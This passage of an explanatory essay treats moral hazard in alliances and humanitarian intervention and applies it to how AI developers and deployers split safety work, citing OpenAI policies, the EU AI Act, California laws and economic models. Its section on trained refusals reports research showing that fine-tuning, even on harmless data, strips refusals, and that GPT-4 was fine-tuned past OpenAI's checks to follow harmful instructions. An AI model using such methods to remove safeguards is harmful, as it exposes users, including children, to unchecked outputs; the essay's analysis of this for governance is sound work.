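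European spending rose over the same period. By NATO's estimates, its European members and Canada together spent about 1.4 per cent of GDP on defence in 2014, 2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its limit on borrowing. It budgeted roughly €108 billion for defence in 2026, up from about €86 billion in 2025. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to aim for 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, including 3.5 per cent for core military needs.

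These numbers are hard to read as a response to the weaker guarantee, mainly because of Russia. Its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave every European government a reason to rearm, and spending was already climbing steeply in 2023 and 2024, when the Biden administration was reassuring its allies. Some of the 2025 spending paid for weapons that governments had ordered earlier. The Trump administration was also demanding higher budgets and hinting that protection might depend on them, so a government could have raised its spending to keep the guarantee rather than to replace it.

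Differences between countries also suggest that the Russian threat drove defence spending. In 2025 Poland spent about 4.5 per cent of GDP on defence and the Baltic states between 3.4 and 4 per cent, while Spain spent about 2 per cent and refused to adopt the new target. American reliability had become more doubtful for all of them, but only Poland and the Baltic states border Russia.

Even so, the comparison doesn't prove that the guarantee has no effect. A country that expects no attack would do little to defend itself even without a guarantee, so losing one would change little. Doubts about America and fear of Russia probably strengthen each other, and it may be impossible to say how much of the Polish budget is due to each. The best evidence that doubts about America matter is Germany's decision to loosen its borrowing limit, which came three years after the invasion but only weeks after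 Washington had quarrelled openly with Ukraine's president and suspended military aid to Ukraine.

### Do protected states start more fights?

Lower spending does not show that a state has become reckless, so researchers have compared how often states with and without allies start disputes. In a 2003 study of the years from 1816 to 1944, the political scientist Ashley Leeds sorted treaties by what their members had promised and looked at when one state threatened or used force against another. Such disputes were less common if the target had allies that had promised to defend it, and more common if the state that might start the dispute had allies that had promised to join an attack or stay neutral. Allies that promise help in an attack encourage attacks, which is the purpose of such promises.

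Promises to defend are the better test of moral hazard. Leeds and Jesse Johnson examined defence agreements around the world from 1816 to 2001. *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011) reports that countries with such agreements were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others. If defence pacts commonly emboldened their members, we would expect those countries to have been more likely to attack.

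The choice of allies could also explain why protected states do not attack more often than others. Governments can avoid reckless partners, just as the old fire insurers turned away owners they suspected. If only cautious states obtained defence pacts, and some became bolder once protected, they might end up attacking about as often as everyone else. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large average effect than against a small one.

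Some scholars have found that defensive alliances are associated with more conflict. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers argued that such alliances provoke rivals, while Leeds and Johnson maintained that they deter them. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* uses a formal model to identify which cases can distinguish provocation from deterrence, and concludes that both sides had included cases that can't. A new analysis of both data sets suggests that alliances provoke only if the two opposing sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter if they do. The explanation may be that a known enemy learns little from a pact against it, while a state that had no quarrel with the pact's members sees it as a threat. If so, the extra conflict comes from the rival's alarm, and the protected state may not have acted recklessly.

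The effect of a guarantee also depends on the treaty's terms. Benson (2012), in *Constructing International Security*, distinguishes promises by when the protector must help. Many treaties oblige the protector to act only if an outside state attacks its ally, but others omit that condition, so the ally can hope for help in a fight it started. Evidence on violent conflict between states fits the distinction, since pledges that allow an ally to strike first in the name of pre-emptive defence can increase violence.

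Nuclear protection ought to be the hardest test, because no ally is more frightening than a nuclear power. Narang and Mehta (2019), in *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, examined crises between 1950 and 2000 to test whether states under a nuclear umbrella were more likely to start a crisis and, separately, whether they were more likely to escalate one. The distinction matters because a protected state could start more crises but back down from most of them, which a count of wars would not show. Any such comparison must also account for the fact that nuclear powers protect states in dangerous places, where crises would be frequent even without an umbrella. South Korea has had many crises with the North, but it might have had more without protection.

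### How often have allies entrapped the United States?

Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours fewer commitments abroad, puts the danger more strongly, warning of entrapment and of allies that behave like reckless drivers. It also points out that alliances among other states between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than ten years on average, while America's alliances since the Second World War have lasted more than forty. A state that expects protection for decades has more time to adapt its behaviour to it, so evidence from the nineteenth century may not settle whether guarantees make states reckless.

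Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, looked for conflicts that the United States would have avoided if it had not had allies. The five possible cases he found since 1945 were the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He argued that even these are unclear. A superpower with many allies can exploit loopholes in its treaties, ignore commitments that would be too great a burden, and use its influence to restrain an ally. Writing later for a wider audience, Beckley concluded that Americans should blame their failed wars on decisions made at home. Brands and Feaver (2017) also think critics overstate the drawbacks of the alliances, partly because the drawbacks are easier to see than the benefits.

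Beckley's count is good evidence against frequent entrapment, but it depends on judging what American presidents would have done without the alliances. Jennifer Lind, in *Review essay do alliances entangle* (2016), called his article excellent but criticised its argument. The count also measures harm to the protector, so it would miss an ally that provoked a neighbour and then found itself alone. His finding may not apply to weaker protectors. The United States could safely disappoint almost any single ally, while Germany in 1914 believed it could not do without Austria-Hungary.

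### Kuperman on Bosnia and Kosovo

Two of Beckley's five cases involve Bosnia's Muslims and Kosovo's Albanians, who were not allies of the United States and had no defence treaty with anyone. During the 1990s, however, outsiders increasingly intervened to stop governments from killing their own people. Alan Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that the expectation of such intervention encouraged both groups to take up arms, and so caused some of the violence it was supposed to stop.

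Kuperman argues that governments usually commit mass killing in response to an armed challenge. He cites a count of 44 episodes from 1943 to 1988, in at least 30 of which members of the victims' group had first challenged the state. Other scholars dispute this reading. On his account, most mistreated groups have a strong reason not to rebel, and in 1995 only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were fighting a sizeable rebellion. A group that expects rescue has less to fear, and its leaders may even want the government to retaliate, because civilian suffering brings the rescuers. Kuperman compares the first response to a car owner who parks carelessly because he has theft insurance, and the second to one who arranges the theft.

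Kuperman considers five explanations for an apparently suicidal rebellion: the group may not believe the government's threats, it may expect to suffer whatever it does, it may think it can win alone, it may expect outside help, or its leaders may not be acting on a calculation about the group's welfare. To choose among the first four, he interviewed at least a dozen leaders on each side of the comparison and checked their accounts against contemporary news reports and what their political opponents said.

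Bosnia faced a clear threat of war if it seceded. After Croatia seceded from Yugoslavia in 1991, Serb and Yugoslav forces took about a third of its territory. Serbs made up 13 per cent of Croatia's population and at least 31 per cent of Bosnia's, and Bosnia had fewer weapons. In early 1992 its Muslim leaders agreed at least twice to a European plan that would have divided the republic into ethnic cantons before independence, and each time withdrew within days. They declared independence in March, after the United States and the European Community had pledged to recognise the new state. The war that followed killed about 100,000 people, and the Muslims accepted a similar division in 1995.

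All the Muslim officials Kuperman interviewed said they had believed that recognition would bring protection. Omer Behmen, an influential figure in the ruling party, said the key was to "put up a fight for long enough to bring in the ...". The timing of secession also fits this account. The Muslims did not secede in 1991, when Serb forces were busy in Croatia but foreign governments were not ready to recognise Bosnia. They seceded in March 1992, months before their military preparations were complete, because they feared the offer of recognition would lapse.

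Kosovo's Albanians had stronger grievances. Belgrade revoked the province's autonomy in 1989 and removed most Albanians from government jobs. But for about eight years their leaders chose peaceful resistance, because they thought an uprising would end in a massacre. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a small armed group, rejected that approach and began attacking Serbian police in strength in late 1997. Hashim Thaçi, one of its founders, later admitted, "We knew we were endangering civilian lives, too, a great number of lives." Another founder told Kuperman that the attacks had no military value. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. Serb forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed around ten thousand before Belgrade gave in after 11 weeks.

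Kuperman's claim is about why the rebellions happened when they did, and it does not shift responsibility for the killing from the people who did it. He also says that intervention has saved thousands of lives and that the prospect of it may have deterred other killings. He implies an offset above 100 per cent for the two Balkan wars, but the offset for humanitarian intervention as a whole cannot be calculated from two cases, because they do not include killings that were prevented elsewhere.

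### What the rebels wanted and what they knew

Kuperman's interviews are unusually direct evidence, since few studies of moral hazard include interviews with the protected party about its reasoning. Their main weakness is that he chose two groups that rebelled and then received help, so he could not see how many groups expected help but did not rebel, or rebelled without expecting any. Leaders interviewed years later may also present luck as strategy, and the KLA's leaders had a success to take credit for.

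Some Bosnian leaders may also have thought that war was coming anyway. Two of them told Kuperman that Muslims would have suffered violence even inside what remained of Yugoslavia, and another said that the leadership knew of Serb preparations for violence as early as February 1991. Kuperman gives more weight to the fact that most of the leaders he interviewed conceded they had not feared mass violence if they stayed in Yugoslavia. But the degree of moral hazard depends on this point, because the more probable the killing is without a rebellion, the less rebelling adds to the danger and the more it looks like self-defence. In *Some Caution, Please*, Bílková includes the probability of genocidal violence among the variables that the insurance concept needs to describe humanitarian intervention properly.

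Critics of the theory also object that some cases should not count as moral hazard because the protectors encouraged the risky conduct. American officials urged Bosnia's president, Alija Izetbegović, to withdraw from the cantonment plan. An Albanian negotiator recalled a foreign diplomat telling him that Kosovo would get no permanent diplomatic presence until five thousand people had died. Like Germany in 1914, these protectors had some part in the decision, unlike an innocent insurer exploited by its customers. The protectors might also have made help depend on restraint, and a full account has to explain why they did not.

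The Bosnian leaders also had wrong information. They expected a few thousand deaths, about as many as in Croatia, followed by a quick rescue, but the war lasted three and a half years. They had overestimated their protection and given up precautions against a loss that nobody was covering. More accurate information might have prevented the rebellion without anyone withdrawing protection, since there was so little to withdraw.

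Refusing to intervene is also dangerous, because a government that expects nobody to interfere has less reason to hold back. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) calls this insufficient deterrence. *The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus, 2013) combines both effects in one model. Outside help strengthens a weak minority and makes war less damaging for it, as critics say, but a credible threat to intervene can also deter a government from atrocities. Which effect is stronger depends on what triggers the help.

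A simpler example, with invented figures, shows why. Suppose a minority's leaders value independence at 100, and the government values keeping the territory at 100. The leaders lose 30 by fighting a war. If the government fights only the rebels, they win one time in five, so rebelling leaves the leaders worse off. If the government attacks civilians, the leaders lose another 20, and their chance of winning falls to 5 per cent without outside intervention but rises to 80 per cent with it. The government will therefore attack civilians only if it thinks the chance of intervention is below 20 per cent. Leaders who expect such attacks will rebel only if they think the chance is above 60 per cent.

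If rebel leaders and the government agree on the chance of outside help, there is no rebellion and no massacre. Below 20 per cent the leaders do not dare to rebel, and above it the government would spare civilians, so no help would come and the rebels would probably lose. A rebellion that ends in massacre requires the two sides to disagree, for instance if the leaders put the chance at 70 per cent and the government puts it at 10. Kuperman asks why the prospect of help encouraged rebels but did not deter governments, and his answers include wishful thinking and uncertainty on both sides.

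The result changes if outsiders help any rebellion, whether or not the government attacks civilians. The government then gains nothing by sparing them, and the leaders will still rebel if they think help is more than 60 per cent likely. Belgrade's conduct in Kosovo looks similar. During 1998 its forces killed far fewer people than they had in Bosnia, apparently to avoid an intervention. Once NATO had started bombing, restraint could no longer prevent one, and the mass expulsions began. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which interventions that make war less destructive for everyone also make it more likely.

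Later, Kydd (2017), in *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities*, modeled a limited American intervention in Syria that would have both strengthened the rebels and penalized the regime for attacking civilians. The model separates these two effects, a distinction that is useful beyond Syria. Arming rebels makes it easier for them to fight whether or not the government behaves well, while punishing a government for attacking civilians targets only the conduct that outsiders want to stop.

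### Conditional promises

A protector can try to deter an attacker without encouraging the state it protects to start a war, by promising help only if the other side attacks first. In the example of the two border provinces, the protector would cover 12 of the small state's costs if the rival attacks and nothing if the small state does. The small state would then defend its own province and leave the other one alone.

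The United States limited its commitment to defend South Korea, whose president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to reunite the peninsula by force. The two countries signed a defence treaty in 1953, and the US Senate attached its understanding that the United States had to help only against an armed attack from outside. In 1954 the United States signed a similar treaty with the government on Taiwan, which hoped to reconquer mainland China, and got it to accept that any use of force except in self-defence would need joint agreement.

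Kuperman (2007), in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, proposed comparable conditions for groups inside a state. He argued that outsiders should help armed rebels only if the government's retaliation is grossly disproportionate, and should reward groups that pursue their aims peacefully. The West did nearly the opposite in Kosovo. It paid little attention to the province during the eight peaceful years and left it out of the 1995 Bosnian peace conference. In October 1998, under threat of bombing, Belgrade agreed to a ceasefire and withdrew troops. The KLA reoccupied the abandoned ground and resumed its attacks, because the threat applied only to Belgrade.

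Conditions on a guarantee work only if the protector can tell who started the fight. Benson found that the best type of promise depends partly on how well the protector can observe the events that lead to war. An ally can provoke a neighbour with smuggled weapons, border patrols or raids by men without uniforms, and then report the neighbour's response as an unprovoked attack. A developer that agreed to pay only for accidents the toymaker could not have prevented would have a similar problem, since it never saw the toymaker's tests. Strict conditions can also bring back the fear of abandonment if the ally worries that the protector will use them as an excuse not to help.

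### Strategic ambiguity

If a protector can't observe enough to set conditions, it can leave both sides unsure whether it will fight. This policy, called strategic ambiguity, works because people usually value what they have more than what they might take. The small state in the example will defend its own province if it thinks its ally is more than 42 per cent likely to help, but will attack the rival's province only if it thinks help is more than 83 per cent likely. An estimate between those figures deters the rival without tempting the small state to attack.

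| Promise by the ally | Small state resists an attack? | Rival attacks? | Small state attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | No |
| Help in any war | Yes | No | Yes |
| Help only if the rival attacks | Yes | No | No |
| A 60 per cent chance of help in any war | Yes | No | No |

Taiwan is the best-known case. When the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, it gave notice to end its defence treaty with Taiwan. A law passed that year commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons and to keep the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but does not commit it to fight. Beijing therefore has to reckon with a possible American response to an attack, while Taipei could not be sure of American help if it declared independence. Washington has sometimes warned Taipei openly. In December 2003 President George W. Bush, with China's premier beside him,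 publicly criticised Taiwan's president for seeming ready to change the status quo on his own. President Biden, by contrast, said several times in 2021 and 2022 that American forces would defend Taiwan, though his officials then said the policy had not changed.

There has been no war over Taiwan since 1979, but China's forces would have struggled to cross the wide strait for most of that time, so this one case can't show how much of the peace is due to ambiguity. Some theory supports ambiguity more generally. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* concludes that it may be best for outsiders to intervene at random, because in some conflicts certainty that they will or won't intervene would encourage one of the parties.

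Britain's conduct in July 1914 is an obvious counterexample to this policy. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused either to promise Germany neutrality or to guarantee support to France and Russia, so Germany could hope that Britain would stay out while France and Russia could hope that it would come in. Benson notes that this is the most famous of many weak commitments blamed for wars. A vague promise keeps the peace only if the adversary thinks intervention likely enough to be deterred and the protected state thinks it doubtful enough to be cautious. The protector has little control over either judgment.

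The same failure occurred more recently in Bosnia. Warren Zimmermann, the American ambassador in Belgrade, hoped that recognising the new state might deter the Serbs from interfering, although the United States had no plan to fight for it. The bluff did not deter Serb leaders, but the Muslim leaders in Sarajevo took it for a promise of protection.

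## What protection do AI developers supply, and what is left to deployers?

Deployers can look up most of what an AI developer will do to protect them, whereas the Muslim leaders in Sarajevo had to guess what their protectors would do. OpenAI, whose model Kumma ran on, publishes its rules, its automatic checks and a long list of tasks that it leaves to its customers. It blocks a few kinds of extreme misuse itself and offers optional tools against much of the rest. Other developers may divide the work differently.

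### Trained refusals

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help acquiring a chemical weapon. This prevents harm in every product that uses the model and requires nothing from the deployer.

A deployer can weaken these refusals, though, and may do so without noticing. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, reviews evidence that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can cheaply undo refusals and leave the model's abilities largely intact. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, and got past the checks on training data and answers. In another, ordinary harmless training data weakened the refusals of both hosted and downloadable models.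 So a toymaker that fine-tunes its bear on bedtime stories to make it sound friendlier might remove some of the protection it is counting on.

### Automatic checks and optional filters

Some filters run outside the model. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted incoming requests by risk, according to its *Safety checks*. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the customer loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back an answer to a suspect user while it runs more checks.

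Deployers cannot turn these checks off, but the checks cover few kinds of risk. OpenAI currently uses them to block users over suspicious requests about biology or chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar system for cyberattacks that applies only to the models OpenAI rates as most dangerous in that field. Neither system is likely to respond when a four-year-old asks the bear about matches.

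OpenAI's free Moderation API scores text and images for sexual or violent content. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends it but lets customers build their own filter instead. The tool only returns scores, so the toymaker's software has to request them and decide what to do with them. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the tool is no substitute for software made to detect child sexual abuse material, and that its category for sexual content about minors covers only text.

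Deployers can adjust another tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, much further. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the deployer supplies a written policy along with the content, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning. The toymaker could write a rule against any talk of fire, but it would have to anticipate the need for one.

This difference matters for moral hazard. The automatic checks resemble the accident-blocking filter in the toymaker model, although they cover little of what a toymaker would test for. The optional tools are more like the children's filter, which depends on accurate age reports, so improving them should encourage care.

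### Rules, sign-up checks and suspension

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, prohibits customers from bypassing the company's safeguards or exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content. Without human review, customers also may not automate decisions that seriously affect people in areas such as credit, housing or medicine. Those who break these rules may lose access, but they can appeal.

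OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", yet it recommends in its best practices that customers attack their own applications to find weaknesses. The two are compatible if the ban covers only tests of OpenAI's own systems, but a toymaker that tests its AI-powered bear also tests the model inside it. A cautious lawyer might advise the toymaker to ask OpenAI for permission before testing.

Until October 2022, OpenAI made customers wait for its approval before launching an application. In November it also dropped the requirement to register applications and relied on monitoring instead. It therefore learns about a product mainly from the product's traffic, after users have begun talking to it.

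OpenAI has since brought back some checks on who its customers are. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that organisations would need to show government-issued ID to use certain future models. The analyst Avivah Litan pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that this verifies the organisation, not its individual users. The check also gives OpenAI no information about the organisation's product. Under the November 2026 policies, companies need prior approval to resell direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to build a model into their own applications.

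Suspension is the strongest restraint, and how widely OpenAI applies it depends partly on the customer's conduct. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that customers send a safety identifier, a code that stands for one user, with each request. The identifier lets OpenAI block a single user who misbehaves, when it might otherwise cut off the customer's whole organisation.

This rewards a kind of care that OpenAI can observe. It also reduces the harm a single bad user can do to the deployer, so the deployer has less reason to screen its users. OpenAI still needs that screening and asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

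| Safeguard | Effect on a loss | How the deployer can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Prevents it | Fine-tuning, sometimes by accident |
| Automatic checks on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks | Prevents it and restrains the deployer | Renting a model they do not cover |
| Moderation tools | Prevents it if the deployer acts on the result | Not using them, or setting them loosely |
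| Usage policies | Restrains the deployer | Breaking them unnoticed |
| Identity checks | Restrains the deployer | Letting in users it has not checked |
| Monitoring and suspension | Restrains the deployer | Moving to a developer with looser rules |
| Copyright indemnity | Pays for it | Ignoring the filters, which cancels the payment |

The only promise to pay in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) is an indemnity for claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. It does not cover a child's injury. So there is little room for moral hazard here, and any drop in care would have to come mostly from risk compensation or crowding out.

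### Hosted and open-weight models

All of these protections except the model's refusals depend on requests passing through the developer's servers, though deployers can install their own filters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer then cannot see their requests or cut off their access.

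*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control a model while people are using it. For fifteen of them, at least one major commercial provider already runs the underlying technology, but Ansari limits this finding to cases where the deployer cooperates and the user has limited skills. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, though those on the hosting platform may survive. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

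Open weights also have an advantage for a careful deployer. Williams and colleagues note that a company with the weights may be better placed to find and fix risks it has introduced than one that fine-tunes through a developer's service. Careless deployers lose the most protection. If the toymaker moves its bear from a hosted model to a downloaded one and assumes the safeguards came with it, only the model's own refusals remain.

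### What the terms leave to the toymaker

OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers responsible for everything that happens under their account, including what users do through their application. xAI, which makes the Grok models, likewise states in its API agreement that it has no direct contract with the customer's users and that the customer remains responsible.

Most of the practical safeguards left to deployers come as advice. OpenAI recommends that customers test with both typical and hostile inputs, have a person review outputs where possible, require users to log in, and let them report problems to a person. It also tells customers to judge whether the model suits their purpose. If a product can take sensitive cybersecurity actions on its own, the customer should check each action against what the customer has authorised, and block it if the check is unavailable.

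For products aimed at minors, the advice becomes mandatory. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires the toymaker to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and suitable for the child's age. OpenAI suggests filters, monitoring with a route for urgent cases, and age checks where appropriate. The toymaker is "solely responsible" for obeying the law, and OpenAI may audit the toymaker and suspend it for serious failures. In June 2025, OpenAI's services agreement also barred customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent.

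OpenAI advises companies that serve minors to use its newest flagship models, which have the latest protections. Kumma was still running on GPT-4o in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out.

Under the guidance, customers must not process the personal data of children under 13 unless they first arrange for OpenAI to keep no record of the data they send. This protects the children's privacy, but it also means that OpenAI has no stored conversations to review if a parent complains about a toy. Its automatic checks can still act on a request as it arrives. The toymaker with the youngest users may therefore have the least supervision after the fact, and needs to keep its own good record of incidents.

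For incidents involving child sexual abuse material, OpenAI suggests a written plan that sets out who reviews a report, who can act on it and how to alert the authorities. It calls its recommendations a starting point, not a "universal standard of care". A toymaker that follows all of them can't assume a court would find that the company had taken enough care.

### Why a general safeguard misses the setting

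The developer could not take over all of this work even if it wanted to. The same instructions for lighting a match can be useful to an adult on a camping trip and dangerous for a four-year-old alone in a bedroom. A filter that blocked them everywhere would annoy millions of adults, and one that allowed them everywhere would fail in a child's toy unless someone supplied information about the user. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about modified models, arguing that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every risk that a change might create, while the company making the change may know too little about the model to spot those risks.

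In the toymaker model, overrating a filter could be worse than having none. The toymaker can overrate it even when the developer's figure is right, by misreading what the figure covers. In an invented example, 30 per cent of the bear's possible accidents involve sex or violence, and the other 70 per cent involve things that are dangerous only for a small child. The developer's filter stops 90 per cent of the accidents involving sex or violence but only 10 per cent of the others, which is 34 per cent overall.

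A toymaker that assumes the filter stops 90 per cent in its own product takes 2.3 units of care and has an accident rate of 6.6 per cent. If it knew that the filter stops 34 per cent, it would take 4.2 units and keep the accident rate at 1 per cent, the same rate as with no filter.

A developer can reduce such mistakes by stating what its safeguards don't cover, as OpenAI does for its moderation tool. But the person who signs the contract for the toymaker may never read documentation written for its programmers.

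### The division of duties in European law

Contracts can move responsibility between the two companies, but they cannot cancel the duties that the law gives each of them. The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than the toy example does. Under the Act, the toymaker is the provider of an AI system, specifically a "downstream provider", because it builds a model into a product and sells it under its own name. A deployer is someone who uses such a system professionally, such as a nursery school that buys the toymaker's bears.

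Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

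A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. When Williams and colleagues wrote in March 2025, it was unclear how large a change this required. That July, the European Commission's guidelines suggested a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, and limited the modifier's duties to the change it had made. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of that computing power, according to a study that Williams and colleagues cite, so hardly any toymaker would reach the threshold.

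The rules for high-risk systems place the most duties on deployers. Providers of such systems must manage risks, test the systems before sale and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it takes on the provider's duties.

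These rules were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Toys have such a law, so the later date could apply to a toy bear if an outside body has to check it before sale.

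In late 2026, the Act's main duties for model developers apply, but its heaviest duties for the companies that build on or use their models do not. Some rules already apply to the toymaker. The Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm, and companies must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. The July amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

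The thresholds don't cover anything that happens after training. Ansari points out that a company can get better results from a model by sampling many answers and picking the best, or by connecting it to tools and memory, and none of that counts towards the 10^25 calculations.

### California's three laws

California has placed duties on both AI developers and deployers. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on large AI developers, and SB 243, on companion chatbots (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). SB 53 requires companies that train the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

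California's SB 243 binds operators, the companies that offer a companion chatbot to the public. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot* explains that the law has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, but not customer-service bots or some video-game characters. An AI toy bear that keeps a child company seems to fit the description, and the operator would be the toymaker, whichever model it rents.

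SB 867, which Governor Newsom approved on 10 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026), goes further for toys. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, describes a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with AI chatbots for children under 16, to give lawmakers time to write standards. Kantra (2026), in *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16*, gives the end date as 1 January 2031. In Shavell's terms, the law sets the activity level to zero instead of trying to make toymakers careful. This works even if nobody can observe care, but it also keeps well-tested toys off the shelves.

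### Should the law regulate modifiers directly?

Williams and colleagues ask how governments should treat downstream developers, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model, from an individual to a multinational. They exclude companies that use a model as it is. The group is large. In 2023 the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000.

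Regulating modifiers directly would let a regulator act against a company that had made a model dangerous, instead of waiting for the original developer to do so. Well-meaning companies would also know their legal obligations, and a simple registration requirement would show governments who is modifying what. However, compliance costs weigh most on small firms, which might leave the market or ignore the rules, and a regulator could not watch thousands of them. Many also lack the model access they would need to find or repair a fault.

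The alternative is to make the original developers responsible for what others might do to their models. The law could require them to test how modification changes the risk, vet customers before letting them modify a model, limit the amount of fine-tuning, monitor for forbidden changes and revoke access. Several large developers already claim to do some of this, and the law would apply to only a few well-resourced companies.

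But if a modifier got round these controls, the regulator could not act against it directly. A developer barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. Fear of penalties might also lead developers to forbid harmless modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods. Most of the controls are impractical for open-weight models.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing voluntary guidance immediately and, when governments regulate the original developers, requiring those developers to reduce the risks from modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only if modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Under the test they sketch, direct rules would apply only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier either knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reason to believe that the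 change could create unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show that the modified model is still safe enough or that they have dealt with the danger.

This caution fits the evidence, since Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular modification. But their order of preference has a drawback under the toymaker model, because rules that bind only the original developer give everyone downstream more protection without any new reason to take care.

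Their test is also aimed at companies that remove safeguards or make a model more dangerous. A toymaker would not meet the test if it left every safeguard in place but tested its bear for two days instead of ten because it relied on them.

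## What do economic models predict when a developer adds safeguards?

Two economic models make different predictions about whether a toymaker would cut its tests from ten days to two because the developer supplies safeguards. In Tsoy's model, a deployer cuts its own safety work by exactly as much as the developer's work is worth to the deployer, until it does none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a deployer that does the same amount of safety work however much the developer has done. Neither model uses data from real deployers, but comparing them shows which facts about a deployer would determine whether it cuts its own safety work.

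### A deployer that aims for a total

In Tsoy's model, safety work means collecting examples, such as how to answer a child who asks about matches, and training the AI model on them. The toymaker's examples come from conversations with its bear, while the developer's come from every kind of use and so help the toymaker less. Training on *n* of the developer's examples helps the toymaker as much as training on *n*^ρ of its own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1/2, 25 of the developer's examples are worth 5 of the toymaker's.

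If the toymaker adds *k* examples, its total is *k* + *n*^ρ. It chooses *k* to minimise

*C*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β + λ*k*

Here *C* measures how much accidents cost the toymaker, β how quickly they become rarer as the total grows, and λ the price of one example. The toymaker stops when another example would cost more than it saves. That happens at the same total, *k*ₘ = (β*C*/λ)^(1/(1+β)), whoever supplied the examples. With *C* = 100, β = 1 and λ = 1, the target is 10. The toymaker therefore adds

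*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ)

The formula counts the model's ordinary training as one example, so *n* starts at 1.

| Developer's examples *n* | Worth to the toymaker | Toymaker adds | Total | Toymaker's accident losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8.3 |

At 25 and 64 examples the offset is 100 per cent, as in the one-party model of care with exponential accident risk. At 144 the developer's work alone exceeds the toymaker's target, so the toymaker stops adding examples and total safety rises to 12. If the toymaker had kept adding 9 examples, the total would have been 21 and accident losses would have been 4.8. Losses are instead 8.3, so the offset is 68 per cent. Total safety never falls, but children gain nothing until the developer passes 100 examples.

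The developer still has a reason to do work that makes nobody safer, because it saves the deployers money and they will pay more for access. Tsoy assumes that the developer negotiates a fee with each deployer after it has done its own safety work, and that the two split what the deployer gains from using the model. Suppose 20 toymakers rent the model for a flat fee, the gain is split equally, and examples cost both sides the same. The developer's best choice is then 25 examples. They cost it 24 beyond the starting point, they save the toymakers 4 each, or 80 in total, and the developer collects 40 of that through higher fees. With 32 toymakers it would choose 64 examples, and with about 69 it would choose 144, provided that each toymaker's target stays at 10. (These figures are calculated here from Tsoy's formulas.)

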